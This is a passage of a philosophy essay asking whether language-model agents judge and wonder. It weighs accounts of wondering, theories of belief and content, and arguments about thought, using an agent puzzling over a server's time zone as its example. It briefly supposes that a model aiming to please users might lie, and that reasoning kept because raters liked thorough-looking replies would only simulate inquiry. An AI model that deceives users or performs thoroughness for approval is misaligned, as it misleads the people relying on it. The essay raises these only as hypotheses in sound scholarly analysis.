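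Deigan also argues from grammar that wondering is not a kind of considering. We can tell someone to eat chocolate, and she can eat it slowly or carefully. "Crave chocolate!" is odd, and so is "I craved it slowly". "Wonder" behaves like "crave", since "Wonder where my keys are!" is just as odd. But people can consider possible answers slowly, carefully or to please the boss. If wondering were a kind of considering, we would expect "wonder" to take the same modifiers. English verbs are weak evidence about minds, but Drucker relies on them as well.

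Deigan's next case is a reviewer of an anonymous manuscript who wonders who wrote it but, to be fair to the author, would rather not know. This is a problem for anyone who says that wonderers want to know, all things considered, but it is what we would expect of a craving, which people can have and resist. The case also fits Drucker's account, since the reviewer might run through the likely authors. But Deigan adds that reviewers can still wonder while refusing to do anything that would give them a better idea of the answer. On Drucker's account, a reviewer who won't consider any candidates isn't wondering, so this stricter version favours Deigan, at least for readers who agree that such a reviewer still wonders.

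In another example, Ann has no interest in a race until a billionaire promises her a million dollars if she comes to know who won. A friend will tell her tomorrow at noon. On her way to meet the friend, she actively wants to know who won, but she isn't wondering. Deigan's explanation is that money can make someone want something but not crave it. On Drucker's account, she isn't wondering because she isn't considering who might have won. Her case therefore counts against equating wondering with an active desire to know, but it doesn't help us choose between the two accounts.

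Deigan's view creates a problem for the Ignorance Norm. Philosophers have traditionally held that cravings simply come over people, who don't form them for reasons and can't be irrational just for having them. If that is so, and wondering is a craving, then nobody, including Beth, violates a norm of rationality merely by wondering. Deigan can still explain why "I know who won, but I wonder who won" sounds wrong. People long for what they think they don't yet have, so "I long to know my own address, and luckily I do" sounds just as odd.

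### Coming up with the answers oneself

Teague takes a position between these two. Wondering about a question requires a desire, but it need only be a desire to improve one's position on the question, above all to understand it better. Such a desire isn't enough by itself. A student in an algebra exam may rush through the early questions because she badly wants to solve the last and hardest one, yet avoid thinking about it until she gets there.

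According to Teague, the idle etymologist does have such a desire, because he weighs the ending of "power" against the French word and so is disposed to improve his grasp of the question. On this account, the desire is very easy to have. Teague concedes that, so far, the disagreement with Drucker could be merely verbal, with one calling a "desire" what the other calls a "mechanism".

A thought experiment is meant to show that wondering differs from being presented with possible answers. At a party, a prankster slips someone a pill that makes her hear a voice in her head. The voice asks what justice is, suggests that it is whatever the mighty want, refutes this and moves on to another suggestion. A device whose function is to improve her position on the question is bringing possible answers before her, which seems to be all that Drucker requires for wondering. Yet she is only putting up with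 the voice, not wondering. Similarly, a tired student who nods along as her teacher goes through the options is checking answers, whereas someone who is wondering comes up with them from her own understanding of the question.

Drucker could reply that nodding along isn't testing an answer, so neither of them is considering anything in his sense. Teague anticipates this and objects that if considering includes so much testing, it already looks like wondering. That is a fair objection to the structure of Drucker's definition, but it doesn't make the pill a counterexample. It is also unclear whether what is missing is a desire. Teague argues that coming up with answers takes more effort, which a stronger desire to understand would explain. But some people produce answers more readily than others because they are better at it, not because they want to understand more.

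### Questioning without thinking about knowledge

Desire accounts face an older objection about animals. If someone pretends to throw a ball, a dog seems to wonder where it went. But a desire to know is a desire about one's own state of knowledge, and many animals don't seem sophisticated enough to have one. Haziza (2022) describes this difficulty while defending the view that curiosity is a desire to know.

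Unlike Haziza, Carruthers (2018) argues in *Basic Questions* that questioning is a basic kind of attitude in human and animal minds that does not depend on language. Because this attitude isn't a desire for knowledge, the dog can have it without a concept of knowledge. Carruthers uses it to explain both curiosity and the questions people ask aloud.

The objection is less damaging to desire accounts than it seems. Teague replies that a creature can want to know something without having the concept of knowledge, as long as it has a state that tends to make it find out and that is satisfied by finding out. Similarly, an animal can be thirsty without any idea of what water does for its body. On either view, then, a language agent could wonder without representing its own ignorance, so evidence that models are bad at recognizing what they know would not by itself show that they never wonder.

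### The line about the time zone

In the record, the agent writes that it wonders whether the time zone changed and almost at once asks to read the server's clock. If that is all that happened, there was very little wondering on Drucker's account. Reading the clock gathers new evidence, and the agent did not visibly test either answer before it issued the command. Teague describes a person who thinks to ask what time it is and looks straight at her watch, and denies that she wondered what time it was. She would have started wondering if she had found her wrist bare.

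Drucker's account fits better if the question is why the report is late, to which a changed time zone is one possible answer. Suppose the agent had gone on to write in its reasoning that a full disk would also have stopped last night's backup, that a crash would have left an error message, and that a wrong time zone would make the report late by a whole number of hours. It would then have been considering several answers as answers and testing them against the evidence it had. The sentence about the time zone would be one step in wondering why the report is late, even if the agent never wondered about the time zone for its own sake.

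The agent's consideration of alternatives must also be guided in the right way, and training could supply that guidance. If models go through alternatives because doing so led to correct answers in training, then by Drucker's test the function of that habit is to improve the agent's position. But if the habit survived because human raters liked replies that looked thorough, its function would be to please them, and text that looked the same would not be wondering. The clause about conscious certainty is another difficulty, because an agent that was never conscious could never stop by becoming consciously certain. Drucker says there are other ways of stopping, and one of them might be enough.

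On Deigan's account, it is harder to show that the line is a case of wondering, because wondering requires a desire, and whether agents have desires depends on one's general theory of mind. Even an agent with desires might be like Ann, since the employee's request gives it a reason to find out about the report, just as the billionaire gives Ann a reason to find out about the race. Deigan's remarks about games leave open the possibility that the agent wonders, because a task set by somebody else might trigger an urge to know, as a game played for exercise triggers an urge to win.

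For Teague, it would matter how the agent got the idea of a changed time zone. If its instructions included a checklist with "time zone" on it, the agent was like the tired student. If it got the idea by relating the lateness of the report to what it knew about servers, it was doing what wonderers do, though Teague would also require a desire to understand. Carruthers's view requires only a state of questioning behind the words, without a survey of answers or a wish for knowledge, but we can't tell from the sentence alone whether the agent was in that state.

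### What can pass for wondering

A thinker can lack an answer without wondering about it. Before the employee wrote in, the agent had no information about the server's time zone, but nobody would say it was wondering about it. Friedman distinguishes merely having no belief about the answer from suspending judgement, which involves keeping the question in mind. Matt McGrath has challenged her claim that suspending judgement requires some interest in the answer. He imagines someone who has to judge whether an employee should lose his job, and who makes herself incurious until better evidence arrives so that she won't decide too early. McGrath thinks she is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that if a genie removed all her interest, she would go back to simply having no opinion. Friedman grants that intuition alone can't settle the case, but neither philosopher thinks this person is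 wondering while she waits.

Uncertainty isn't wondering either. If a model gives "yes" and "no" almost equal probability after a question about the time zone, that doesn't show that it is wondering, because a person can be evenly balanced between two answers without thinking about either. A person can also wonder while leaning clearly towards one answer, as Archer's bank customer does.

Drucker observes that a question, unlike a sneeze, can be sincere or insincere, and he takes this to show that sincere questions express an attitude. An admirer who asks a rally, "Isn't this the greatest president in history?" isn't wondering about the answer, and neither is someone who quizzes a friend on the date of a battle to help her revise for a test. The same may be true of an agent that ends each reply with a question because its instructions require one.

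Searching is the easiest of these to mistake for wondering, because language agents do so much of it. In an example from Friedman, a detective and a rubbish collector pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring, because only the detective is trying to find out who committed the crime. Similarly, an agent whose instructions tell it to read the clock whenever a report is late would issue the same command as the agent in the record, without trying to find anything out. Even real inquiry needn't include wondering, since Ann is trying to find out who won without wondering about it. In Teague's example, lost hikers try to work out the way from what they know of the terrain, then give up and look it up on a phone. When they look it up, they are still trying to find the way, but they have stopped wondering about it.

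Different behaviour would therefore be evidence of wondering on each account. Suppose one agent goes methodically through the possible causes of the late report, rejects the poor ones for good reasons and drops the matter completely when the employee says it no longer matters. Drucker could say that this agent had been wondering. Deigan would see no sign of a craving, though the agent might have had a weak one that passed. Suppose another agent keeps returning to the late report after being given other work, and does that work less well as a result, but never weighs one cause against another. Deigan could count this as evidence that the agent was wondering, provided that it can have desires at all, but Drucker could not.

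## What general theories of mind imply about language agents

If judging is activating a belief, only something with beliefs can judge, and if wondering is a craving to know, only something with desires can wonder. Whether language agents do either therefore depends partly on what it takes to have beliefs and desires, or any states that are about something. Some philosophers look for the answer in a system's internal states, some in its behaviour and some in its conscious experience. Most of them have focused on lasting beliefs and desires, so it takes some work to apply their theories to thoughts that occur at a particular time.

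### Internal states that stand for things

On a representational theory, someone believes that a clock is slow if she has an internal state that represents it as slow and functions as a belief. The hard part is explaining what makes a state represent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) collects five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation and argues that language models meet each of them.

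To represent something, an internal state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also affect what the system does. An observer might work out the position of the pieces in a board game from a model's internal activity, but that activity does not represent the position if it plays no part in the model's next move. Jerry Fodor added that the state's effects must resemble ordinary reasoning. Other philosophers require the relations among states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Others require a history of selection. For example, toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states were better at catching flies.

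Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet these conditions by citing experiments that read or alter models' internal activity, most of them on models from before 2025. The condition about selection is the easiest to dispute, because language models didn't evolve. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training plays the same role as natural selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, while mutations are random, but they see no reason why this difference should matter.

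A sceptic can accept this and still say that training selects states only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model that keeps track of physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière answer differently, by pointing to the later training on people's preferences, which can preserve a state because it helps the model give factually accurate answers. This second answer is more convincing, because the later training partly rewards accuracy about the world.

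A state that represents the clock as an hour off may still not be a judgement, because a supposition can have the same content. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a believer must also mark some claims as true and use that mark to decide what to write. Researchers disagree about whether models do this, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

On Goldstein and Levinstein's account, a model's weights would hold its standing representations, and the activity that a prompt sets off would contain its occurrent thoughts. They use this distinction to respond to Grace Helton, who argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it in response to strong contrary evidence, and that they ought to do so only if they can. A model's weights don't change in ordinary use, which seems to rule out beliefs, but the model does adjust to new evidence in its context. Goldstein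 and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument is compatible with a model having occurrent beliefs even if it has no standing ones. Such a model would be an odd thinker, because it would judge things without having any settled beliefs. An agent that can correct its own notes might have both occurrent and standing beliefs.

### Sentences in a file

Many representationalists also hold that people think in something like a language, with parts that combine according to rules. This would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have a language of thought, and that it is English. They argue that the English sentences in an agent's memory can be true or false and also guide what it does, and that people can predict its behaviour by treating these sentences as its beliefs and desires.

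This is too quick. A cook's recipe cards also contain sentences that affect what she does, but she has to read a card before she thinks anything about it. Similarly, the model has to turn each note into lists of numbers before it can use it, and it is a further question whether it then works with anything like a language. Millière and Buckner describe networks that have learned to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, whatever the values are, but say it is still debated whether such networks have a language of thought.

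The theory also implies less about judging than about belief. Some philosophers count a much-used notebook as part of its owner's memory, but they don't suppose that she is thinking every entry in it all the time. An agent's harness puts a saved note into the context at a particular time, but that can't be judging either, because the harness would do the same with a note listing the explanations the agent had ruled out. If the agent judges that the clock is off, it does so when the model treats the note as true while working out what to do, and we can't tell from a sentence in a file whether this happened.

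### Patterns of behaviour

Dispositionalists pay less attention to a system's internal structure. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reach a similar position by asking how an observer would make sense of someone. Dennett holds that any system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well.

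Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable theories of these kinds imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, as long as the relevant dispositions don't include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Their best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the agent's files saying that it wants something. The agent in Smallville that planned the Valentine's Day party asked everyone in town what they would like to do there, and it is hard to say what united those conversations other than the aim of holding a party.

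Such theories make beliefs rather easy to have. On Stalnaker's definition, a simple program that learns by trial and error might have beliefs. Dennett excludes thermostats by counting a system as a believer only if citing its beliefs explains it better than describing its physics or its design.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more cautious verdict, although Goldstein co-wrote both papers. One reason for doubt is that models only produce text, which may seem too narrow a range of actions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a 2024 study of bargaining games in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, changed their offers or demands after playing the other side. Agents that write software are better evidence, because they divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan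 when it fails.

The reason they take most seriously is instability. Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They offer two possible replies. Perhaps each session produces a different agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and the inconsistent ones are lies. The second reply is risky because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please somebody.

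Goldstein and Levinstein add three worries about agents with tools. The agents' goals come from users' prompts, they start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and instructions instead of a coherent set of desires. The worry about memory doesn't apply to an agent that keeps notes. The worry about prompts is weaker than it seems, since employees also take many of their goals from other people. The third worry is harder to dismiss, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still unclear whether language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

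Patrick Butlin's work suggests that language agents could be agents without having desires. As Millière and Buckner report his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it towards a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of goals through learning. Most language agents get their goals from their designers, so they don't have desires in this sense. If this is right, a sentence in a file saying that the agent wants to hold a party isn't a desire, however well it guides the agent. Stalnaker's definition doesn't mention where a disposition came from, so a dispositionalist can reject Butlin's requirement that goals be learned. On Butlin's view, an agent could search for an answer and weigh up the possibilities without any desire to know. That might count as wondering on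 Drucker's account, but not on Deigan's.

Behavioural theories don't easily explain judging. An interpreter could say that the agent came to believe the clock was wrong when it stopped looking for other causes, and on Jenkins's view that change could itself be the judgement. But the woman on the train who thinks "Yes, it's locked" already believed it and does nothing differently afterwards. She had that thought at a definite moment, and her behaviour doesn't reveal when. Davidson said that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker believes, so either he was wrong or his claim doesn't extend to judgement. Some dispositionalists include dispositions to have other mental states, which might cover her case, but they then have to say what those states are.

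### Content from consciousness

Some philosophers think that content depends on consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, mentions John Searle, who held that a state can't genuinely be about anything without consciousness, and Kriegel, who grounds at least some content directly in conscious experience.

One attraction of this approach is that it seems to avoid a problem for other theories, which have trouble specifying exactly what a state represents. If flies usually cause a state in a frog's brain but bees occasionally do too, the state might represent only flies, or it might represent either flies or bees. As Millière and Buckner explain, philosophers who want a naturalistic theory usually try to resolve this by appealing to the state's function. A philosopher who starts from consciousness can say that a person has no such difficulty with her own thoughts,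 because she is aware of thinking about a fly. But it is unclear whether being aware of a thought settles its content so precisely.

Theories that ground mental content in consciousness bear most directly on occurrent acts. Conscious episodes happen at a time, so on these theories thoughts such as judging get their content first, and beliefs get theirs by some connection to those thoughts. Pitt, for example, holds that we credit an unconscious woman with beliefs because of what she would consciously affirm. If these theories are right, language agents never judge or wonder unless they are conscious, no matter what they write or do.

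Weaker versions treat consciousness as one ingredient among several. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in the cluster that makes up a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on this view, an agent that had all the other dispositions but lacked these would be a borderline believer, a little like Schwitzgebel's Juliet. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent that felt nothing would have no desires.

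Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against both requirements by imagining that an advanced alien species contacts us. They think we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive about what we would say, but a critic could reply that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious. Shevlin similarly points out that psychologists explain the behaviour of animals from chimpanzees to insects without first assuming that they are conscious. This shows that talk of mental states is useful without that assumption, but Searle's opponents need to show more than its usefulness.

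Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, doubts an assumption behind the dispute, that there is a hidden fact about whether an unfamiliar creature is conscious. Following the later Wittgenstein, he thinks that words such as "conscious" have meaning only through their connection with what people can observe and share. After getting to know such a creature in a world they share with it, people might or might not come to treat it as a fellow conscious being.

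### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Their evidence is plain descriptions of what it does, such as that it understands and answers a question about the capital of France. We rely on such descriptions when we deal with people, without first looking for a theory that justifies them. Cappelen and Dever then argue holistically that, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, nobody can rationally separate answering a question from the beliefs and intentions that make answering it a coherent thing to do. On this argument, if ChatGPT answers questions, it has beliefs and intentions, and these bring a whole network of other mental states with them. Cappelen and Dever say that the argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in a larger system.

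Cappelen and Dever also defend the evidence against quick dismissals. They compare calling a model "just" autocomplete to arguing that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player, or that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. This reasoning is closely related to the redescription fallacy. Another bad argument is that a system has no mind because it makes mistakes. Children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

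These replies are good, but they don't justify inferring a mind from the description. "Answer" has a weak sense as well as a strong one. A departures board answers a traveller's question about when her train leaves, but it would be silly to infer that the board believes anything. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this weak sense, the description is plainly true but doesn't imply that ChatGPT has beliefs. In the strong sense, an answer expresses what someone thinks. If ChatGPT answers in that sense, it does have beliefs, but we can't tell that the description is true just by using the program.

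Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT understands them. They are probably right that many people mean it literally, but those people could still be mistaken. When we judge that another human being understands us, we have much more evidence than one conversation. The holistic step is also open to doubt, because something may have some mental states without having the whole network. Many people would say that a dog has beliefs about where its ball is but not intentions about what its owner should think.

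The argument has an advantage over the behavioural theories because everyday descriptions cover mental acts as well as beliefs. We say that a chatbot has changed its mind or is working out an answer. Yet this gives no independent support for the claim that agents wonder. When an agent writes "I wonder whether the server's time zone changed", an observer will naturally say that it is wondering, but only because it wrote that sentence, whose meaning is in dispute.

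### Words without intentions

Some critics go further and deny that the sentence has any meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

They illustrate the first premise with Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat. But what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determined what she meant by "bat".

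The premise has to cover all words, even those that are not obviously ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and people could have adopted any number of conventions for using them. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. A speaker's intention determines which convention she is following, although the people around her limit what she can reasonably intend.

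One reply appeals to borrowed reference. People who have never met Aristotle can use his name to talk about him because they got it from others, in a chain leading back to him. Millière and Buckner describe several philosophers who think a model's words could refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. Some of these philosophers think a model can borrow a reference without intending to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that this can happen in special cases. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in a window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat, her word means whatever the other person's did. But a model that composes a new sentence about a bat isn't repeating any particular speaker, so nobody else's intention can determine what the sentence is about. This is a good objection to the idea that borrowing alone could explain how a model's words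 refer.

The second premise is weaker, at least for agents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that models learn only from text, but some models are also trained on images. The premise also assumes an answer to the question that theories of mind are supposed to settle. Suppose the agent writes "The clock is an hour off" and then resets the server's clock, not the one on the office wall. On Stalnaker's account, this sort of behaviour would make it true that the agent had a belief about the server's clock. Anyone who denies that the agent had a belief or an intention needs a different theory of what these are.

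Whether an agent's words have meaning is a separate question from whether it thinks. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who recites French sentences phonetically without knowing French. Her sentences may mean nothing when she says them, but she has many beliefs. A library book contains meaningful sentences but doesn't judge anything. The claim that models lack intentions and other attitudes is therefore more damaging to the case that agents judge and wonder than the conclusion about meaning is. If that claim is true, agents don't judge, whatever their words mean.

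### Thinking without senses

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller give the best-known reason for denying that models can have the right intentions. In their story, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a very intelligent octopus listens in on telegraph messages between two islands and learns the patterns well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then somebody invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is because it has only ever encountered signals, and that language models are in the same position.

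Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt that thinking about something requires direct contact with it. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing affects the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activity. A state may not even need to be caused by what it represents. A fall in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, and the reading represents the storm although neither causes the other. They also suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

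David Chalmers defends the more general claim that there could be a pure thinker, which thinks but has no senses. Mathematics is the easiest case to imagine, since proving a theorem doesn't seem to require sight. The fact that every mathematician we know of learned to count by handling or seeing things doesn't show that nobody could learn differently. Thoughts about particular objects are a harder case, because a pure thinker would need some link to one particular clock rather than to another exactly like it.

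Language agents have such a link through their tools. Many models also accept images, so requiring thinkers to have senses would at most exclude the models that don't. Millière and Buckner report, however, that on Mollo and Millière's view, adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because what matters is whether training selected the model's states for representing it. That seems right, since a camera would not help a system represent the world if the system only used the pictures to find words that usually go with them. The possibility of a pure thinker removes one reason for saying that no existing system could think, but it doesn't show that any of them does.

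### Playing a part

Shanahan suggests that we think of chatbots as playing characters with beliefs, much as an actor plays Hamlet. When the actor delivers Hamlet's soliloquies, the audience doesn't think the actor is considering suicide. On this view, people can use words such as "believes" to predict what a chatbot will say without assuming that it has a mind.

He is cautious about attributing belief to a simple chatbot because, without tools, it can't compare what it says with the world and correct itself. He accepts that it is more reasonable to speak literally of belief in agents that can consult the world, and that when an agent sends real emails and buys real things, there is little difference between playing an assistant and being one. But in 2024 he thought that such agents had no needs or desires of their own, since they had no body, personal history or memory of their lives, though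 he added that a longer existence and a lasting memory might change this. Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, which is at least a small step toward lasting memory.

Shevlin objects that the comparison with acting seems to require a mind. An actor can portray an angry character because she knows what angry people do and intends to behave like one. If there is no mind behind the chatbot's performance, it is hard to see why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well. A sceptic might compare the chatbot to a parlour game in which each player adds a line to a story after seeing only part of it, and the result can be intelligible even though no one person wrote it. But Shevlin thinks this comparison fits the erratic models of a few years ago better than current assistants, which have more stable personalities and respond to what they find on the web.

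His objection doesn't show that the character's thoughts are real. An actor playing a detective may have to work out who committed the fictional murder, but she doesn't wonder about it as the detective does. Similarly, a model that made a character wonder about a time zone would need to represent what a curious engineer might ask next, and this could involve judgements about engineers without any wondering about the time zone. The comparison works less well once the agent reads a real clock. If it plays the engineer well enough to find the fault, it has done what the engineer would have done to find it.

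### Undemanding and demanding states

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a position between Cappelen and Dever's and the sceptics'. If we exchanged letters with someone for years and found her coherent, knowledgeable and interested, we would presume she had a mind, even if we had never seen her. They think we should presume the same of chatbots unless we find a good reason not to. The presumption covers states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which we can understand in undemanding terms. They advise more caution about demanding states, and their main example is conscious experience.

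Critics often try to defeat the presumption by pointing to failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model fails tasks that anyone with a given ability should manage, we should be less confident that it has that ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but warn that a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake was more like a problem of perception than of reasoning.

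Judging seems undemanding if it consists in activating a belief and beliefs are undemanding. But if a judgement must be conscious, as Dorsch and Jenkins hold, it is a demanding state, and the presumption doesn't cover it.

Wondering is more complicated because a mental state can depend on how a system works inside without involving consciousness. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" mental concepts, which depend fairly little on a system's inner workings, from "deep" ones, which depend on them more. Shevlin counts belief and desire as shallow, and nausea as deep. Some people report having no mental images but are still good at working out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they do the task without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, so having images must involve more than getting the right results.

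Carruthers's basic questioning attitude is plausibly a shallow state. Drucker's wondering is deeper, because it depends on the function of the mechanisms behind it. Deigan's craving could be deeper still. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that genuine attraction might be a disposition that comes from reasoning about one's goals rather than from compulsion or habit. A language agent could have such a disposition, but this account describes craving poorly, because people often crave things in spite of their reasoning.

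On the middle view, if judging is just activating a belief, we could presume that an agent judges. We could also presume that it wonders on Carruthers's account of wondering, but on Drucker's or Deigan's we would first need to know more about how the agent works.

### Who would be thinking

In 2025 Chalmers asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. We can also ask what is doing the judging when an agent writes "The clock is an hour off". It might be the model, one running instance of the model, the character the model plays, or the whole agent with its memory.

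The model is unlikely to be the thinker of this particular thought. The same weights can serve thousands of people at once, producing arguments for a claim in one conversation and against it in another, so if the model were the thinker, it would constantly make contradictory judgements. Weights also do nothing until a program runs them. If they hold standing representations, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the model is a better candidate for having something like beliefs than for judging.

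Treating an instance, meaning one run of the model on one growing text, as the thinker avoids both problems. The relevant activity happens in the instance at a definite time, and it isn't a problem if another instance writes something contradictory elsewhere. This fits the suggestion that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The drawback is that such thinkers don't last long. If the agent raises a question today and answers it from its notes tomorrow, the thinker that finds the answer is not the one that wondered.

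The character seems to last longer, since an assistant can have the same name and manner in every session. But Shanahan argues that a model doesn't play one fixed character. It plays a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the program picks each word, partly by chance. An engineer could rerun the model from just before "The clock is an hour off", and the character might blame a full disk instead. If the character is the thinker, its judgement depended on which words the program picked. That would be strange if the judgement was supposed to explain the words, but less so if writing them was the judgement.

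The whole agent, including its files and tools, is the best candidate for the subject of any mental state that lasts for days, because it can keep a question open while no model is running and return to it later. But engineers might replace the model overnight with another company's and leave the files alone. The agent would have the same notes and the same unfinished task, but almost everything that had done the thinking would be gone. We say that a company still wants to know why its sales fell even after all its staff have changed, but many people would deny that the company does any wondering beyond that of its employees.

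So it was most plausibly a running instance that judged that the clock was off, and the whole agent that wondered for any length of time why the report was late. In a person, the same thinker would do both. If different thinkers did them here, the agent wondered but only a part of it judged, unless an instance's judgements also count as the agent's. When someone's hand waves, we say that she waved, but the inferences of her early visual system aren't hers. Whether an instance is more like the hand or the visual system may depend on what the rest of the agent does with its conclusion.

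## The argument that thinkers must be rational, and the reply that models only associate

Philosophers who disagree about what beliefs are can still agree that thinkers generally respond sensibly to their evidence. Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use this idea in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, but also that if it thinks, it is not rational, so it does not think at all.

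The argument is valid, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. If its premises are true, ChatGPT neither judges nor wonders, since both are ways of thinking. A language agent built on a similar model would then need something besides the model to do its thinking.

### Evidence about words

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from either entail the conclusion, meaning they guarantee its truth, or confirm it. Someone who believes that a clock shows three and that the real time is two can correctly infer that the clock is an hour fast, but not that a server's disk is full.

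By their first premise, Stoljar and Zhang mean that thinkers are rational by and large, which allows for the systematic mistakes psychologists have found in human reasoning. They don't present it as a necessary truth. They support it with a thought experiment about a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support any of the conclusions it draws. They say we would do better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is a spectacularly irrational one.

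The second premise depends on what a model's evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang think that if ChatGPT has beliefs to reason from, they are about statistical patterns in English words, while its conclusions are about the world. It would then constantly confuse words with the things they stand for, like someone who inferred that the city of Paris has five letters because its name does.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a nightly report is late, and it replies, "The server's clock is wrong." On this view, the chatbot's evidence would be roughly that, in English text, those words often follow questions about late reports. That evidence supports the conclusion that the words are likely to come next, but not that this server's clock is wrong. Stoljar and Zhang allow that the chatbot might draw only the conclusion about the words. Its inference would then be correct, but it would be thinking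 about words at best, and they consider this a minor concession.

However, facts about words can be evidence about the world. A historian who finds "the harvest failed" in dozens of parish records from the same year has good evidence that it did, provided she also believes that the clerks wrote down what they saw. A model with a similar belief about the people who wrote its training text could correctly infer much about the world from what they tend to say. This wouldn't help the chatbot with the clock, because nobody had written about that server. An agent that reads the clock has better evidence.

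It is also doubtful that a model's beliefs must be about words just because its input is text. On several of the theories of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein examine, a model's internal states can be about the things its training text describes. Stoljar and Zhang contrast their argument with Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that has only ever encountered signals. The arguments do differ, since Bender and Koller's is about understanding and Stoljar and Zhang's is about responding to evidence. But Stoljar and Zhang's second premise seems to require that a model, like the octopus, can think only about signals, because a system that could think about other things would not have to commit this fallacy.

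### Bad inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that if something is irrational over a period of time, it is making incorrect inferences during that time. Making incorrect inferences is still inferring, and inferring is a kind of thinking, so anything irrational thinks.

The step most open to doubt is that an incorrect inference is an inference, since some adjectives cancel the noun they modify. A fake diamond, for example, isn't a diamond. But when a mathematics teacher finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's work, she concludes that the pupil reasoned badly, not that the pupil didn't reason.

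This is convincing about individual mistakes, but it doesn't refute Stoljar and Zhang. They can agree that anything irrational thinks and still hold that every thinker is mostly rational. The two claims conflict only if something could make mostly incorrect inferences, and the teacher's experience doesn't show that anything could. An illegal move is a mistake in chess, but someone who pushed the pieces around with no regard for the rules wouldn't be playing chess at all. Gottlieb and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask why we should prefer to say that a hopelessly irrational individual doesn't think. Stoljar and Zhang assert this preference in their thought experiment without giving much of a reason for it.

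Interpretationism could support the first premise. If to have beliefs is to be predictable as a rational agent, as Dennett holds, then nothing that is irrational most of the time could be a thinker. But interpretationism also counts against the second premise. An interpreter can predict what ChatGPT will say about France far better by taking its answers to be about France than by supposing that it keeps mistaking words for countries. When its answers are interpreted as being about France, many of its inferences are correct.

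### Three theories of inference

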